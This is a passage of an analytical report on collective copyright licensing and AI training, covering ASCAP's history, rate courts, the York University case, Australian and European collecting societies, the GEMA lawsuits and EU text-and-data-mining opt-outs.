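A blanket licence also removes the incentive to look for cheaper music. The Justice Department gives the example of a broadcaster with ten programmes, eight of which use ASCAP music. If a blanket licence costs $80,000, the broadcaster saves nothing by switching one of the eight to other music. If it instead pays $10,000 for each programme that uses ASCAP music, the total is the same at first, but it saves $10,000 for each programme it switches.

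### The radio boycott of 1941

By 1940 ASCAP represented nearly all American songwriters and music publishers, and its repertoire accounted for about 98% of performances. According to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, it had charged radio stations 5% of their advertising revenue since 1932 and then demanded 15%. Time's *Radio* reported in 1941 that ASCAP asked the networks for 7.5%, which is probably more reliable because the report is contemporary.

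The broadcasters had already set up a substitute, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939 and set aside $1.5 million for new music, according to Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music*. BMI's president toured the country to sign up stations and returned in January 1940 with 160 contracts, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950). Stations also bought 73,692 shares in BMI during its first licence period, NAB Reports (1941) reported, so ASCAP's customers owned its new competitor.

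On January 1, 1941, all the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's music, which took more than a million songs off the air. They played older music that was out of copyright and new songs from BMI, which concentrated on blues, country and gospel. Radio World calls the early BMI tunes mostly third-rate, but in spring 1941 a BMI executive said record companies had sold over ten million records of music by BMI and its affiliated publishers. The National Association of Broadcasters (1941) wrote to "American music-lovers" that stations were "not now permitted" to play ASCAP's songs, although the stations themselves had turned down the licence.

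Mutual, one of the smaller networks, settled in May, agreeing to pay 3% of its receipts for four years and 3.5% after that. This gave it ASCAP's music before its rivals. The boycott ended in October, when ASCAP accepted 2.75%, little more than half its old rate and just over a third of what it had asked the networks to pay.

ASCAP's income fell by less than its rate. Its general manager estimated that Mutual's terms would bring in $4.2 million a year if the whole industry adopted them, about 12% less than ASCAP's 1940 revenue. In 1961 ASCAP took in $33.1 million, mostly from broadcasters, and BMI another $12.7 million (Broadcasting, 1962), while consumer prices had only about doubled since 1940. Songwriters therefore earned a good deal from a lower percentage of a growing industry's revenue, and a second society was now competing for their songs.

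### Decrees and rate courts

In February 1941, during the boycott, the Justice Department brought criminal and civil cases against ASCAP, alleging that its members had agreed not to compete with one another. ASCAP settled the civil case in March by accepting a consent decree, a court order agreed between the parties, which still governs it in amended form. The decree barred ASCAP from taking exclusive rights, so members could also license their songs themselves, and required it to treat similar customers alike. Since 1950, a customer that can't agree on a fee with ASCAP has been able to ask a federal judge to set a reasonable one. BMI accepted a similar decree in 1966, and a judge has been able to settle its fee disputes since 1994.

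The decrees also took away the societies' strongest threat, which was to withhold their music. BMI has to offer a licence to anyone who asks, so it can't refuse to deal with the broadcasters as they did with ASCAP in 1941, when they boycotted its songs.

Rate court judges look for the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, but they can't calculate it directly. A federal appeals court explained why in February 2026, in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (FindLaw). One more performance of a song costs the songwriter nothing, so in theory competition would push the price to zero. If a powerful society faces powerful buyers, economists can't predict where the price will settle between the least the society would accept and the most the buyers would pay. Judges therefore start with earlier voluntary deals, called benchmarks, and adjust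 them for differences and for changes in the market.

In BMI's rate dispute with concert promoters, Live Nation, AEG and their affiliates paid about 90% of the fees under the promoters' licence. The promoters had been paying BMI an effective 0.21% of ticket revenue, or 21 cents on a $100 ticket. BMI asked for 0.8% of a wider revenue base that included service charges, VIP packages and sponsorship. Its economist, Catherine Tucker, adjusted 16 other licences to make them comparable. She reasoned that if a promoter would pay $5 for one society's songs at a concert and used twice as many of BMI's, it should pay BMI $10.

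After a five-week trial, the judge rejected the foreign licences as benchmarks and found that the rest implied rates between 0.21% and 0.54%. The judge then set a rate of 0.5% on a wider revenue base that excluded sponsorship. The appeals court overturned this decision. It saw no change in economic circumstances that justified more than doubling the promoters' historical rate, and no American benchmark had used such a wide base.

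BMI ended the old licence in 2013. Thirteen years later, BMI still has no final rate, and the promoters paid an interim fee at the old percentages while the case went through the trial court. In August 2026, BMI asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Blatt 2026, *Certificate of Word Count*). BMI and radio stations settled without a ruling, raising BMI's headline rate from 1.78% of revenue to 2.14% for 2022 and 2.20% for 2026 to 2029, according to Radio Ink's *BMI, ASCAP Secure Big Radio Rate Hikes With RMLC Settlements*.

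Judges rely heavily on earlier deals as benchmarks when setting fees, so the first deals in a new market can affect prices for decades. A tribunal setting a fee for AI training would probably start from the licences developers have already signed. Rightsholders agreed to many of those licences while it was unclear whether developers needed permission, which may have kept prices down.

### How Canadian universities stopped paying

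Access Copyright licenses the copying of books and articles in Canada outside Quebec. By 2010 York University was paying it C$3.38 a year for each full-time student, plus 10 cents for each page copied into course packs, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *York University v. Canadian Copyright Licensing Agency (Access Copyright)* (2021). At that rate, a university with 40,000 full-time students would have paid about C$135,000 a year, excluding course-pack fees.

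That year the government proposed adding education to the purposes covered by fair dealing, Canada's counterpart to fair use. Access Copyright's director, Maureen Cavan, warned that schools would save money right away and that authors and educational publishers would bear the cost later, according to The Algoma News' *Letter to the Editor Regarding Bill C-32* (2026). The bill lapsed, but Parliament made the change in 2012.

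As York University's licence ran out, Access Copyright asked the Copyright Board, the tribunal that sets societies' fees, for an interim tariff. York paid the tariff from January to July 2011 and then refused. Access Copyright sued in 2013 and won at trial, but in July 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that York didn't have to pay, because a tariff limits what a society can charge people who accept its licence but doesn't require anyone to accept one.

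If York had copied unlawfully, the authors and publishers could have sued for infringement, but Access Copyright could not because it didn't own the copyrights. The court therefore declined to decide whether York's copying was fair dealing. In non-binding remarks, it suggested that judges should consider the students' purposes as well as the university's (Sookman, 2021, *Certified tariffs not mandatory says SCOC in York v Access Copyright*).

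York University didn't have to pay Access Copyright, the collecting society that sued it, because the society had no right to the money. York never won on fair dealing, a defence that two lower courts had rejected. Access Copyright had combined its members' works into one licence, but it couldn't combine their infringement claims into one lawsuit, and an author has little reason to sue a university over a few photocopied pages. The authors who sued Anthropic were able to combine their claims because they brought a class action.

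The tribunal was also slow. The Canada Gazette published the university tariff for 2011 to 2014 in December 2019, five years after the period ended (*Statement of Royalties to Be Collected by the Canadian Copyright Licensing Agency*, 2019).

Nearly all Canadian universities left the licence, and publishers reported an 80% fall in royalties from them, according to Times Higher Education's *Canadian universities battle to preserve copyright exemptions*. Access Copyright's own estimates of the loss are about C$30 million a year in that article and C$21 million in its 2023 annual report. In 2024 it took in C$14.1 million and distributed C$7.7 million, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its chief executive and other staff had left in a 2023 restructuring. Canadian publishers were still calling for copyright reform in November 2026, according to Albanese's *ACP Applauds Budget Boost for the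 Canada Book Fund* (2026).

Music did much better in Canada under the same Copyright Board. SOCAN, the society for songwriters and music publishers, had royalty revenue of C$587.1 million in 2025, including C$141.7 million from abroad. Its members assign their performing rights to it, so it can sue in its own name. A radio station that plays whole songs all day would also struggle to claim fair dealing.

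### How an Australian society kept its income

Australian universities also wanted to pay less, but they couldn't walk away. Under a compulsory licence, Australian law lets them copy limited amounts, such as one chapter of a book, without permission but requires them to pay. If the two sides can't agree on a fee, either can ask the Copyright Tribunal to set one.

Australian universities' agreement with the Copyright Agency, a collecting society, ended in December 2018. The universities argued that copying under the licence had fallen by about 50% since 2013 because they licensed more material directly from publishers and used more open-access work (Universities Australia, *UA Copyright Q and A*). While the case was pending, the tribunal ordered them to pay A$16.25 million a year, half the 2018 fee, for distribution to the agency's members. They also had to put the same amount into escrow,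 so they couldn't save money by delaying (Copyright Agency, *Licence Fees from Universities*, 2022).

The two sides settled before the tribunal ruled. According to Universities Australia, the universities agreed to pay A$31 million a year for 2019 to 2022, A$28.5 million for 2023 and 2024, and A$27.5 million for 2025 and 2026. The latest fee is 15% below the 2018 fee, or about a third below it after inflation. Creators and publishers lost some income as universities changed how they obtained material, but much less than in Canada. The Australian figures suggest that some of Canada's fall would have happened without any change in the law.

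The Copyright Agency (2025) took in A$133 million from all sources in 2024-25 and paid out A$112 million. Its revenue was nearly A$5 per Australian, while Access Copyright takes in less than 50 cents per Canadian outside Quebec. The two currencies are worth roughly the same. The societies' licences differ, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

### What makes a large buyer pay

Comparing Canada and Australia suggests that the law matters more than the size of the society. A developer that can train lawfully without a licence has no more reason to buy one than York had. Even if developers need permission, the society or its members must be able to sue at a reasonable cost.

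A large repertoire doesn't guarantee bargaining power. ASCAP had almost all the popular music in 1941, but radio stations chose which records to play and could switch to other music. SESAC, a much smaller American society, has about 3.6% of the market, but TVMLC, which negotiates for local television stations, says SESAC has monopoly power over them. A local station buys programmes that already contain music, so it can't replace SESAC's songs.

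AI developers are closer to the radio stations because they choose their training data in advance. They can leave out a society's books if they can identify every copy, and they can commission or generate other text, as the broadcasters did with songs. A blanket licence is worth more to a developer that has scraped the web and can't tell whose work it has copied, especially if the licence also covers authors who never joined the society. Some European countries allow this through extended collective licences, which include non-members unless they opt out. *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (Smith, 2025) explains that under EU rules the society must be "sufficiently representative" of the rightsholders. American copyright law has no extended collective licences.

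Sellers also weaken a society when they make deals outside it. Australian universities argued that they should pay the Copyright Agency less because they had direct contracts with publishers. Many of the largest news and academic publishers have already sold directly to AI developers, so a society that tried to license text now might have mostly the work of smaller publishers and individual authors to offer.

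Large buyers can stay united more easily. The broadcasters built BMI together, and one organisation negotiated for all 39 Australian universities. Mutual settled separately in 1941, but only after ASCAP had offered it a much lower rate. A handful of AI developers would need even less coordination, although an agreement among them to refuse a licence could break antitrust law.

A tribunal raises creators' income only if the buyer has to pay the fee it sets. The American rate courts and Canada's Copyright Board exist largely to protect users from high charges. Australia's tribunal also limited the society's power, but universities had to pay during the dispute. Compulsory licences also have a drawback for rightsholders, who can't refuse them. Smith, general counsel of the publishers' organisation News/Media Alliance, quotes a former head of the US Copyright Office, who said that a compulsory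 licence "limits an author's bargaining power". A large publisher may well do better by bargaining alone, but a textbook author who could never negotiate with 39 universities loses much less by giving up the right to refuse.

### Are the societies monopolies too?

Collecting societies have also used market power against their customers. The 1941 complaint against ASCAP alleged that it refused licences to users who had protested about its fees and let large publishers control the society. In 2000 the Justice Department said that ASCAP had for decades resisted offering broadcasters a realistic per-programme licence, even though its consent decree required one. ASCAP had asked for much higher rates for that licence and demanded burdensome reports.

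Small users get less protection from rate courts because few can afford a case. Independent concert promoters have paid BMI and ASCAP higher rates than the association of big promoters has. One would expect this gap if large buyers bargain better, but it doesn't prove overcharging, because collecting from many small customers costs more.

Having more societies can leave both users and songwriters worse off if each society controls music that users need. Suppose 100 cafés value music at amounts spread evenly up to $100 a month. A single society maximizing its revenue charges $50, half the cafés sign up, and it collects $2,500 a month. If four societies each control songs that every café needs, each charges $20, because it ignores the customers the other three lose when it raises its price. The total price is then $80, only 20 cafés sign up, and the societies collect a combined $1,600. An AI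 developer that had to buy licences from dozens of national societies could face the same problem, and startups would probably drop out first.

A fee based on revenue reduces the burden on startups, and a rule that similar customers pay the same rate stops a society from punishing particular customers. Neither measure removes the antitrust risk. In 1948 a federal judge barred ASCAP from licensing cinemas, because film producers could buy performance rights directly from the copyright holders when they bought the right to put the music in a film. Developers could make the same argument against a society that licensed the works of large publishers, which already sell to them directly. The argument would be weaker against a society that licensed individual authors and small presses, because it's impractical for developers to negotiate with each of them.

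## Will AI developers buy voluntary collective licences?

Collecting societies have offered licences for AI since 2024, mostly to employers whose staff use AI tools. The companies that build the largest general models have bought a lot of material directly from big publishers, but none appears to have bought a voluntary collective licence for training.

### Licences for the workplace

The table lists several of the workplace licences described in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025). Huss-Ekerhult and Baris work for IFRRO, the international federation of societies that license text and images.

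| Society | Country | What the licence allows | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Clearance Center | United States | Use of works in a company's internal AI systems | July 2024 |
| VG Wort | Germany | Training and output inside a company or public authority | Announced in 2024 |
| Copyright Licensing Agency | United Kingdom | Use of works in staff prompts to tools such as ChatGPT | Early 2025 |
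| Copyright Agency | Australia | Use of works in staff prompts, and sharing the results internally | February 2025 |
| Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance | Japan | Internal use for tasks such as summaries | April 2025 |

Many employers could buy these licences, so no single one can hold the price down. But several societies added the AI rights to annual licences that companies already held, so creators gain only if the annual fee goes up. The rights are also narrow. The Australian licence rules out training AI systems, and VG Wort's doesn't let a company sell the summaries it produces. A developer that wants to sell a model to the public needs a broader licence. In March 2025, the Copyright Clearance Center said it would soon offer one.

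### The British training licence

Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses schools and businesses to copy published text, has designed a licence for AI developers. It covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and the agency will indemnify buyers against third-party infringement claims, according to its *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*. It doesn't cover images. The agency developed the licence with Publishers' Licensing Services, which represents more than 4,500 publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which has about 130,000 members.

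The licence has been slow to arrive. The Copyright Licensing Agency promised it for the third quarter of 2025 in *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*. That December the agency's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a parliamentary inquiry that it would launch in the next year, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). Tobitt's *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (2026) reports that the publishers' society opened the scheme to all kinds of publishers, including non-members, on March 10, 2026. Publishers have to opt in. The society plans an online store where AI companies can get the files.

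The agency has not published a price and tailors each licence to the buyer. No buyer seems to have announced a purchase by December 2026, and the Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still called collective licensing "a possible route". Dederding told the inquiry that interest was coming particularly from businesses that want to train small language models. There would be more of these businesses than big AI labs, but each would probably have less to spend.

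The licence would have to bring in about $306 million a year to pay the authors' society's 130,000 members an average of $1,000 each, assuming that the societies deducted 15% and publishers took half of the rest. The conference speakers put known revenue from AI data licensing since 2023, across all kinds of seller, at $3.2 billion. An annual fee of $20 million, about what Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times, would give the average author $65. If only a tenth of the authors took part, the same fee would give each about $650, but a developer would presumably pay less for a tenth of the books.

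Two societies for visual artists have not joined the licence. Reema Selhi of DACS, one of the two, told the inquiry that a developer might have found the same picture in a book, on its cover or in someone's photograph of a gallery wall. Unless developers disclose their sources, DACS can't tell which licence should cover the picture.

### Music, the Nordic countries and websites

STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched what it described as the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Its first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that helps people make AI versions of songs. This shows that at least one AI company will buy such a licence, but it is weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI would pay.

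In 2024 GEMA, the German music rights society, asked companies that offer AI music generators for 30% of their net revenue, plus a share of the generated music's later earnings. The 30% is roughly twice the share of streaming revenue that songwriters and their publishers received in Britain in 2021. Such a rate might be reasonable for a service that depends entirely on songs, but a company that sells a general chatbot would be very unlikely to agree to it.

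Nordic societies license AI uses too. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser in Finland's finance ministry, asks whether some of these licences comply with EU law. She is concerned about licences for uses that copyright exceptions already allow. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder hasn't objected. If that exception covers AI training, developers gain little from licensing works whose owners haven't objected. Still considers it uncertain how far the exception covers generative AI, but fairly clear that developers need permission to include protected works in a model's output. The societies may therefore find output easier to license than training.

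The RSL Collective, a nonprofit launched in September 2025, tries to do the same for websites. Publishers add licence terms to the file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. They can ask for a fee each time a crawler collects a page or a model uses it in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium backed the scheme at launch, but no large AI developer had committed to paying. The standard terms would save developers from negotiating with each site, but crawlers can ignore them.

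### Why the large developers have stayed away

APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, complained in 2026 that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. It titled a statement about OpenAI "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay".

OpenAI's public position concerns the law more than the price. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said in September 2026 that the company could not build a training centre in Australia under current copyright law, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). The Australian government has refused to relax that law. But copyright generally applies country by country, so a developer can copy Australian songs in Texas under American rules. Australian universities could not avoid the Copyright Agency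 by copying abroad, because their students were in Australia.

British artists had a similar experience. DACS contacted almost every company that makes image generators, and Selhi told the Lords inquiry that many wanted to wait for the outcome of a government consultation on copyright. DACS also has a bank of about 200,000 images, a few of which exist nowhere else. No AI company was interested in paying for it because, Selhi said, they could probably get the material free elsewhere. Artists were more willing to make a deal, and 84% of the 1,000 that DACS surveyed would license their work if they were paid.

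Competition also discourages developers from buying licences. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who used to work at the AI company Stability AI and now runs a nonprofit that campaigns for creators, told the inquiry that some investors had refused to back a company because it paid for training data and its rivals did not. A voluntary licence would not remove this disadvantage, as a law requiring every developer to pay would. Newton-Rex has seen the most demand for licences in music, partly, he thinks, because record labels tend to sue.

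### GEMA goes to court

GEMA sued OpenAI in 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It chose them for a test case meant to start licensing talks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026). In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, after simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in answers, as Hollich (2026) summarises in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the judges thought it covered copies made for analysis and not a model that could reproduce the lyrics. The judgment was not final, since OpenAI could appeal.

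This ruling probably gives GEMA more bargaining power over hits than over the rest of its catalogue, because models are more likely to memorise hits. Under this reasoning, a songwriter whose lyrics ChatGPT can't reproduce has a much weaker claim.

A second case went further when the AI music generator Suno lost to GEMA in Munich on most points in July 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. The court examined six compositions and found that Suno had infringed copyright in its outputs, by memorising the music, by offering the model to the public, and by copying the songs for training in the United States. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges held that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany on the American copying. They then applied American law, spent 30 pages on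 fair use, and decided against Suno, which had scraped the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions.

If higher courts agree, developers will find it harder to avoid European collecting societies by training elsewhere. A developer that obtained its copies lawfully might still win on fair use. Unlike Access Copyright in its case against York University, GEMA can bring infringement claims itself.

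The EU's highest court has also been considering generative AI in Like Company v. Google, heard in March 2026. According to Hollich, the exception allows training, but outputs may infringe. On that view, a European society would have to bargain mainly over outputs and over works whose owners had opted out of training.

### Could one licence cover enough works?

Supporters of collective licensing, such as Gervais and Finlay, argue that a collecting society spreads the cost of negotiating over many works. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris add that copyright exceptions are a risky basis for a business. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, an exception must apply only to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Large-scale copying for AI is more likely to fail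 the second condition if rightsholders could have sold a licence for it. Authors seem willing to sell, since 81% of the British authors in a survey of more than 13,500 would support a collective licence.

The argument that licensing markets weigh against fair use extends to collective licences, which the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) includes in its list. A collective licence can therefore help rightsholders in court even if few developers buy it. But in the California cases, Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. The argument is circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one.

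Sceptics, including Matthew Sag and Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubt that collective licensing can work for models trained on much of the internet. Collecting societies don't cover most of that text. A society with a million books of 130,000 tokens each could license 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. The developer would still need a legal basis for copying the forum posts, blogs and product reviews that make up much of the rest. If fair use provides that basis, it probably covers the books as well.

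Wolters Kluwer raises the same problem within publishing. A voluntary licence covers only rightsholders who know about it and join, and small creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so. The catalogue is therefore incomplete, and the licence can't give developers the legal certainty they would be paying for. In a 2025 questionnaire, the Council of the EU found that licensing by collecting societies for AI training "remains rare in the EU".

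Both sides are partly right because they have different buyers in mind. A licence that covers 1% of the text is no substitute for scraping the web, but a company fine-tuning a medical model only needs a good collection of medical journals and textbooks. The conference speakers named medical literature, academic journals, news, reference works and local-language material as the areas of strongest demand. Since the biggest publishers often sell directly, a society has most to offer where many small publishers hold the good material, as with trade magazines or books in smaller languages.

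The cost of distributing the money is a serious objection only when each author's fee is small. If finding and paying an author costs $10 a year, that is 15% of a $65 payment but 1% of a $1,000 payment. Collecting societies can reduce this cost by adding AI fees to the payments they already make for photocopying, though this doesn't help creators who don't belong to one.

### Extending the licence to non-members

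Extended collective licensing is meant to fill the gaps in a society's catalogue by applying its terms to non-members unless they opt out. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris explain that the society must treat members and non-members equally when it distributes the money. The system began in the Nordic countries, and the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania, Slovenia and Malawi have versions of it.

A collective licence that the law extends to non-members is worth more to a developer than an ordinary one because it removes the risk of a claim by an author who never joined. The effect on creators is less certain. Suppose a society has 10,000 members and the law extends its licence to another 90,000 authors. If the developer pays twice as much for the larger catalogue, each member's payment falls to a fifth of what it would have been, and non-members receive the same amount if the society can find them.

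EU law allows these licences only for well-defined uses where asking each rightsholder individually would be impractical. Training on millions of works probably meets that condition, but a society also has to be sufficiently representative, and it is hard to see which society could represent everyone who has written on the web. The licence is valid only in the country that authorises it, so a developer training in several countries might need several licences. The society must also publicise the licence so that non-members can object. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled against a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books because the scheme didn't make sure that authors actually learned of the planned use.

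Creators may not want extended licences either. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree that would have allowed them for AI training, but withdrew it in January 2025 after many creators objected. Creators who don't want AI trained on their work would have to find out about the licence and opt out.

An extended licence also remains voluntary for the developer. It makes buying more attractive but, unlike a mandatory scheme, can't compel anyone to buy.

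### Bargaining together without breaking the law

Creators could put more pressure on developers by refusing to license their work individually, but in the United States they would risk a price-fixing case. The Supreme Court gave collecting societies some leeway in Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979), when it held that courts should weigh the benefits and harms of a blanket licence, partly because no songwriter could offer such a licence alone. Members of the collecting societies ASCAP and BMI were also free to license their songs individually.

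Members' freedom to deal separately helps a society stay within the law, but it also lets a developer that dislikes the society's price approach them one by one. If the members promise one another not to do so, the society gains bargaining power but looks much more like a cartel.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that competition pushes the price of easily copied information towards zero, so the gains go to whoever has the computing power and capital to exploit it. They expect AI to make this worse because it makes information easier to extract from public material. They want governments to change this.

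Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers form coalitions within each industry. Each coalition would negotiate with developers over pay, permitted uses and reporting, and its members would try to stop developers from taking their material without a deal. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission would issue guidance or create a legal safe harbour so that coalitions need not fear antitrust cases. Vincent and colleagues also suggest that American states might be able to protect coalitions through a doctrine that exempts some state policies from federal antitrust law.

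Such a coalition differs from an ordinary collecting society mainly in its threat to withhold data. The theoretical intermediary that could triple a creator's pay depended on the same threat. A safe harbour makes a joint refusal legal, but developers keep the copies they already have and can still buy from publishers outside the coalition. Vincent and colleagues don't estimate what a coalition could earn, and they acknowledge that collective action could go too far and create harmful "labor cartel" conditions.

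Publishers are already working together in a more limited way. In October, Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that the newspaper had joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing deals. Common standards are easier to defend under competition law than common prices, and they could reduce the cost of each deal. A broad safe harbour would let large publishers also bargain jointly over prices, though they need it least. Limiting the safe harbour to freelancers and small presses would be easier to justify, but a developer could refuse their terms and still buy from the large publishers.

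## Does a right to opt out earn creators money?

Freelancers would need a legal safe harbour to refuse developers together, but any rightsholder in the European Union can already refuse alone. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has opted out.

Opting out can earn creators money only indirectly, by letting them bargain. Once a rightsholder has objected, a developer that wants the work is supposed to ask permission, and the rightsholder can name a price. This works only if the objection is legally valid, the developer obeys it, and the developer would rather pay than leave the work out of its training data.

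For most creators, that last condition is the hardest to meet. In the earlier example of 1,000 interchangeable works worth 100 units, a developer loses 0.5 units if the owners of 100 works object, so it will pay those owners at most 0.5 units in total. The owners of the other 900 works, who stayed silent, get nothing.

### What Article 4 allows

Vrakas (2024) explains in *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining* that the text and data mining exception allows the use of works that nobody has reserved without permission or payment. In *The Battle for Data*, a study that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends this as a compromise because developers don't have to license every item. He also accepts that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners.

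Only the rightsholder can opt out, and the rightsholder may not be the creator. A novelist who has signed over her digital rights depends on her publisher to opt out. Opting out also does not stop universities and museums from mining works for scientific research, which a separate article of the directive allows.

The directive says that rightsholders should reserve their rights in online works in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The picture came from an agency's website whose terms of use, written in ordinary language, banned automated copying. The first court suggested that such a ban might count if software could detect it. According to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the Hamburg Higher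 Regional Court disagreed. It required a reservation that machines can interpret, and found that Kneschke had not shown that the ban met this standard in 2021.

Rightsholders have no agreed standard for opting out. The European Commission took comments until January 2026 on which opt-out signals are workable, according to the law firm CMS. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still called for a standard, along with an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry would particularly help illustrators, because a notice on an illustrator's own website doesn't cover copies of her pictures on other people's blogs.

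An opt-out is worth much less if it comes late. Article 4 lets developers keep their copies for as long as the mining requires, and it doesn't require them to remove a work from a model they have already trained. So an author who objects today is bargaining mainly over future models, and over new books more than old ones.

### Does the exception cover AI training?

The EU's lawmakers wrote Article 4 before ChatGPT existed, and courts are still deciding whether it covers generative AI. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI over memorised song lyrics but accepted that Article 4 generally covers data mining for AI training, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*.

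Like Company v. Google is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, published his opinion on November 3, 2026. His proposed solution does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduces them in answers. It relies on a special EU right that press publishers have over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles and because training isn't an "online use" of them. He added that, as a rule, the exception permits training on protected works.

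Szpunar's second point carries less weight than the rest of his advice because he warns, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) reads the law more narrowly. It argues that the text and data mining exceptions must meet the international three-step test, so they can't excuse every kind of unlicensed development. Szpunar considered the test and did not think it required a different reading.

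If the judges agree with him, developers can train for free on any work they can lawfully access, unless its owner has objected. A ruling that training falls outside the exception would help creators far more, because developers would then need permission for every work they copied in the EU, including works by people who didn't know Article 4 let them object.

Publishers did better on chatbot answers. In Szpunar's view, Google may infringe their right if Gemini gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier. It may also infringe if an answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The facts in an article remain free to use. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the one example in the case, a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary gave the dimensions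 of a pool that the article never mentioned, and Szpunar thought it probably didn't infringe. A publisher whose articles Gemini paraphrases loosely, or gets wrong, may therefore have nothing to sell.

### Who objects

Most website owners who object do so in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) brings together several counts:

| Group of sites | Share restricting AI crawlers |
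|---|---|
| The 2,000 sites with the most text in three AI training datasets | 26.5% |
| A random sample of sites in those datasets | 3.4% |
| The million most popular sites (full block on OpenAI's GPTBot) | 10.6% |
| Top news sites in ten countries (block on OpenAI, end of 2023) | 48% |

These studies differ in method and date, but large sites and news publishers clearly object far more often than ordinary sites. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), restrictions on popular sites surged at first and then rose more slowly, and a small but growing number of sites now invite AI crawlers.

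Many of these signals aren't a creator's own decision. Website software or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. Squarespace, which hosts websites for many artists, offers a switch that blocks AI crawlers, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced that it would add AI preferences to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. Such defaults could protect people who would never edit the file themselves, but a developer might argue that a setting chosen by a hosting company is not an express reservation by the rightsholder. Few people use TDMRep, a protocol built for stating Article 4 reservations. Only 45 hosts in one set of web data had a TDMRep file.

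Opting out could still give good sources some bargaining power if poor sources stay open. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable ones restricted AI crawlers more, and that the gap was growing. A developer that honored every opt-out would be left with a worse selection of news, so it would have some reason to pay for better reporting. But it would need only a few reputable publishers.

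### What refusing costs

A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* reports that when researchers tested bots with files on their own servers, compliance varied by type of bot. Creative Commons told the Commission that there was "no respect for existing tools". Some sites therefore block AI crawlers at the server. Ignoring a valid reservation can be infringement in the EU, but an individual writer will struggle to find out that it happened, let alone pay for a lawsuit.

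Blocking can also lose a site readers, and how many depends on the company it blocks. In June 2025 the head of Cloudflare said that Google crawled about 18 pages for each visitor it sent to a publisher, OpenAI 1,500 and Anthropic 60,000. A publisher would lose few visitors by blocking Anthropic, but losing its place in Google's search results could ruin it.

Szpunar concluded in his legal opinion that his reading of the law left publishers "in a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. He also noted that Google uses the same bots for search and its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that this undermines Szpunar's conclusion, because a publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can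 base its answer on another publisher's article. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020, and that Szpunar cites none of them.

Schrepel's objection is strong for publishers of routine news, whose stories other outlets also carry, and weaker for a trade journal with no close rival. It also applies more to chatbot answers than to training, because Google has let sites refuse Gemini training separately since 2023.

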